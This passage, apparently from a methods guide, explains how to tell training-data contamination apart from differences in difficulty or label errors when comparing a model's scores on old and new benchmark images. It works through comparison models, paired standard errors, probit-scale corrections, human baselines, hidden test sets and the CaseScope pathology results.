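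Wrong labels are a particular danger if a test builder keeps only pictures that current models get wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this with two human relabellings of ImageNet. According to the main one, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the pictures that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, the share was 61%. On the remade ImageNet test, the share among such pictures was 67%, although Recht and colleagues had reviewed the set by hand to remove errors.

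Guo relates the error rates before and after such a selection by

θ = π*c* / *f*

where π is the share of wrong labels at the start, *c* the share of wrongly labelled pictures that the selection keeps, *f* the share of all pictures that it keeps, and θ the share of wrong labels among those. Suppose the evaluator has 650 receipts, of which 13 (2%) have a wrong recorded total, and keeps the 65 that a model appears to misread. The model will be marked wrong on nearly all 13, so about 20% of her "hard" set would have a wrong answer. A large fall on that set would say little about contamination.

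### Adding a comparison model

New images can also hide contamination if they are easier than the old ones. A clean LLaVA-1.5 scored 69.29% on pictures that Park and colleagues had redrawn, compared with 37.78% on the originals. To measure such differences in difficulty, the evaluator can test a second model that she knows was not trained on the old receipts. This might be a model whose open training data she has searched for copies, or one whose training ended before the old collection was published. The drop in the second model's score is an estimate of how much harder the new receipts are.

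| | Old receipts | New receipts | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| Comparison model | 75% | 70% | 5 points |

The tested model fell by 10 points more than the comparison model. If the four scores are independent, the variance of this excess fall is the sum of their variances:

(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 400 = 0.00151

The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is 3.9 points, so the 95% interval is 10 ± 1.96 × 3.9, or about 2.4 to 17.6 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the excess, but its size is very uncertain.

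The two scores are not independent, because both models read the same receipts. Both are likely to misread a total covered by a coffee stain, so if the sample happens to contain many stained receipts, both scores go down and the difference between them changes little. A paired analysis accounts for this by comparing the two models receipt by receipt.

On the old receipts, the tested model made 20 errors and the comparison model made 100. Suppose they shared 16 of these. The tested model was then right on 84 receipts that the comparison model got wrong, and the reverse happened on 4. On the new receipts, they made 80 and 120 errors. If they shared 60, the counts are 60 and 20. For each set, let *b* and *c* be these two counts and *n* the number of receipts. The variance of the difference between the models is

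[(*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)²] / *n*

Adding the variances for the two sets gives a standard error of 3.0 points and an interval of about 4 to 16. The estimate from the same answers is still 10 points, but it is now more precise. If several questions share a picture, the evaluator should also treat the picture as the unit of analysis, since one blurred photograph can cause errors on every question about it.

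The same calculation changes how we should interpret Park and colleagues' experiment, in which RealWorldQA leaked into a large training set. The contaminated LLaVA's score fell by only 1.8 points on the redrawn pictures, but the clean model's score rose by 4.3, so the excess fall was 6.1 points. With 440 items and no pairing, the interval would still run from about −3 to 15 points.

### Scores near 100%

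Subtracting one model's drop in score from another's assumes that harder images lower every model's score by the same number of points. This assumption fails for models that score near the top of the scale. A model that misreads 2% of easy receipts may misread 4% of harder ones, while a weaker model's error rate may rise from 25% to 35%.

Recht and colleagues found that their results fitted better when they converted each accuracy *p* to *N*⁻¹(*p*), where *N* is the cumulative normal distribution. This probit scale turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2. In their simple model, each picture has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill. If one test is harder than another but its pictures vary in difficulty to the same degree, every classifier's score is lower by the same amount on the probit scale. The last column below converts some of their CIFAR-10 results to this scale.

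| CIFAR-10 model | Old test | New test | Fall in points | Fall on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| VGG, an older network | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 0.44 |
| Random features, an earlier method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |

In percentage points, the weakest model seems to have been affected four times as much as the best, but the two models' scores fell by almost the same amount on the probit scale.

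In the receipt example, the comparison model's fall from 75% to 70% is a drop of 0.15 on this scale. The same drop would take the tested model from 95% to about 93%. It fell to 80%, which is about 13 points lower than expected. Subtracting the comparison model's 5-point fall from the tested model's 15-point fall would give a gap of only 10 points.

The correction can also reverse the conclusion. Suppose the comparison model falls from 99% to 98%, while the tested model falls from 75% to 70%. By plain subtraction, the tested model's fall is four points larger. On the probit scale, the comparison model's fall predicts that the tested model will drop to about 66%, so it did better than expected. The evaluator should choose a comparison model of similar accuracy if she can, and report the result on both scales. High scores also limit what memorisation can add, since a model that can already read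 98% of the old receipts can gain only two more points.

### Human readers and matched pairs

Testing people on the same pictures can help show whether the new ones are harder. Nine graduate students labelled the CIFAR-10 pictures that Recht and colleagues' models most often got wrong, without knowing whether each came from the original or the new test. On average, they scored 0.8 points higher on the new ones. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) cites an experiment in which people were about as accurate on the new ImageNet pictures as on the originals.

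If people do equally well on both sets, the new images are probably readable and correctly labeled, but they may still be harder for a model. People had little trouble counting the legs in altered images of animals, while models miscounted them. A model that shrinks its images may also be unable to read small print that a person can read easily. If people do worse on the new set, the evaluator has good reason to suspect that it is harder or has wrong labels.

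The same people should read both sets, because human scores depend heavily on who takes part. For the *CaseScope* pathology test, Zhang and colleagues gave 120 cases to two readers at each of four levels of training. On average, first-year residents diagnosed 60.0% of the cases correctly, and fully trained specialists 86.3%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 77.5%, so whether it reached "human level" depends on which group it is compared with.

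Matched pairs reduce the need for such judgements. The evaluator can use the same phone, lighting and angle to photograph Maria Muster's old specimen and Ilka Torven's specimen of the same design. The photographs then differ mainly in the pages' field values. She still has to check that neither name is harder to read, and a comparison model can help with that.

A better design is to collect all the pictures at once, then choose some at random to publish and keep the rest secret. Recht and colleagues recommend keeping such a hidden set for several years. The two sets differ only by chance, so if a later model does much better on the published one, it is unlikely to be because the secret pictures were harder. Publishing more pictures makes the comparison more precise. For a model that reads 90% of receipts, comparing 50 published receipts with 500 secret ones gives a margin of error of about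 nine percentage points. With 500 of each, the margin is under four.

### A fall in the unexpected direction

*CaseScope* has 436 cases from a hospital's private teaching library and 800 from published atlases. If contamination were the main difference between the two sets, models should do better on the atlas cases, which anyone could have copied. The team also expected the atlas pictures to be easier, because the atlas editors had chosen typical examples.

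For the 347 diagnoses found in both parts, the four commercial models scored 13.0 points lower on the atlases than on the library, while the 28 open models scored 0.9 points higher. If the library had been public and the atlases new, an evaluator comparing the two groups of models would have found an excess fall of 13.9 points and might well have blamed contamination. But a search of a collection of public pathology images had found no copies of either part.

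The scoring rule may explain part of this pattern. A question counted as correct only if the model chose the right diagnosis in all ten orders of the options. No open model did this for more than 17.9% of the library cases, so their scores had little room to fall. With ordinary scoring of all cases, the best open model, Qwen3.5-9B, fell from 50.6% to 41.7%, almost as much as Claude Sonnet 5.5, which fell from 78.3% to 68.5%.

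The atlas cases also had fewer pictures each, but the commercial models still scored 15.4 points lower on them when the team compared only two-picture cases from both parts. Zhang and colleagues could not separate the remaining causes, which include the quality of the reproductions and the choice of wrong answer options. The lower score also does not prove that the atlases were absent from training, since the models may have scored even lower without having seen them.

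### Choosing a model and predicting its errors

The two parts of *CaseScope* agreed much better on how the models ranked. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.83 across the 32 models, with a 95% interval of 0.59 to 0.96. Some of this agreement comes from the commercial models' lead in both parts. Among the open models alone, the correlation was 0.74, low enough that many models with similar scores could have swapped places.

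A benchmark can therefore help someone choose a model even if its scores don't accurately predict performance on new images. A company that picked the top classifier on the old ImageNet test in 2019 would also have had one of the best on the new pictures, but it would have expected 83% accuracy and got 72%.

Rankings are less reliable when models have trained on different data. Most of the ImageNet classifiers had learned from the same public training set, whereas vision-language models learn from different and often secret collections. If a test leaks into one model's training data, that model can rank above a better one. Label errors also make small differences at the top unreliable. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) reports that early gains on the original labels were almost perfectly correlated with gains on corrected labels, but that the correlation was much weaker for newer models.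 When Guo corrected the labels in one part of a difficult benchmark, models in the top ten moved by up to two places.

A company that wants to know how many receipts its staff will have to correct needs an estimate of the model's accuracy on its own receipts. At 1,000 receipts a day, the tested model's 95% accuracy on the old collection would mean 50 errors a day, and its 80% on the new one would mean 200. If the new receipts resemble the company's own, it can use the 80% figure without knowing whether contamination or difficulty caused the fall. However, a collection limited to four receipts per shop is not a random sample of any company's receipts. A company whose claims come mostly from two supermarket chains should test the model on several hundred of its own recent receipts.
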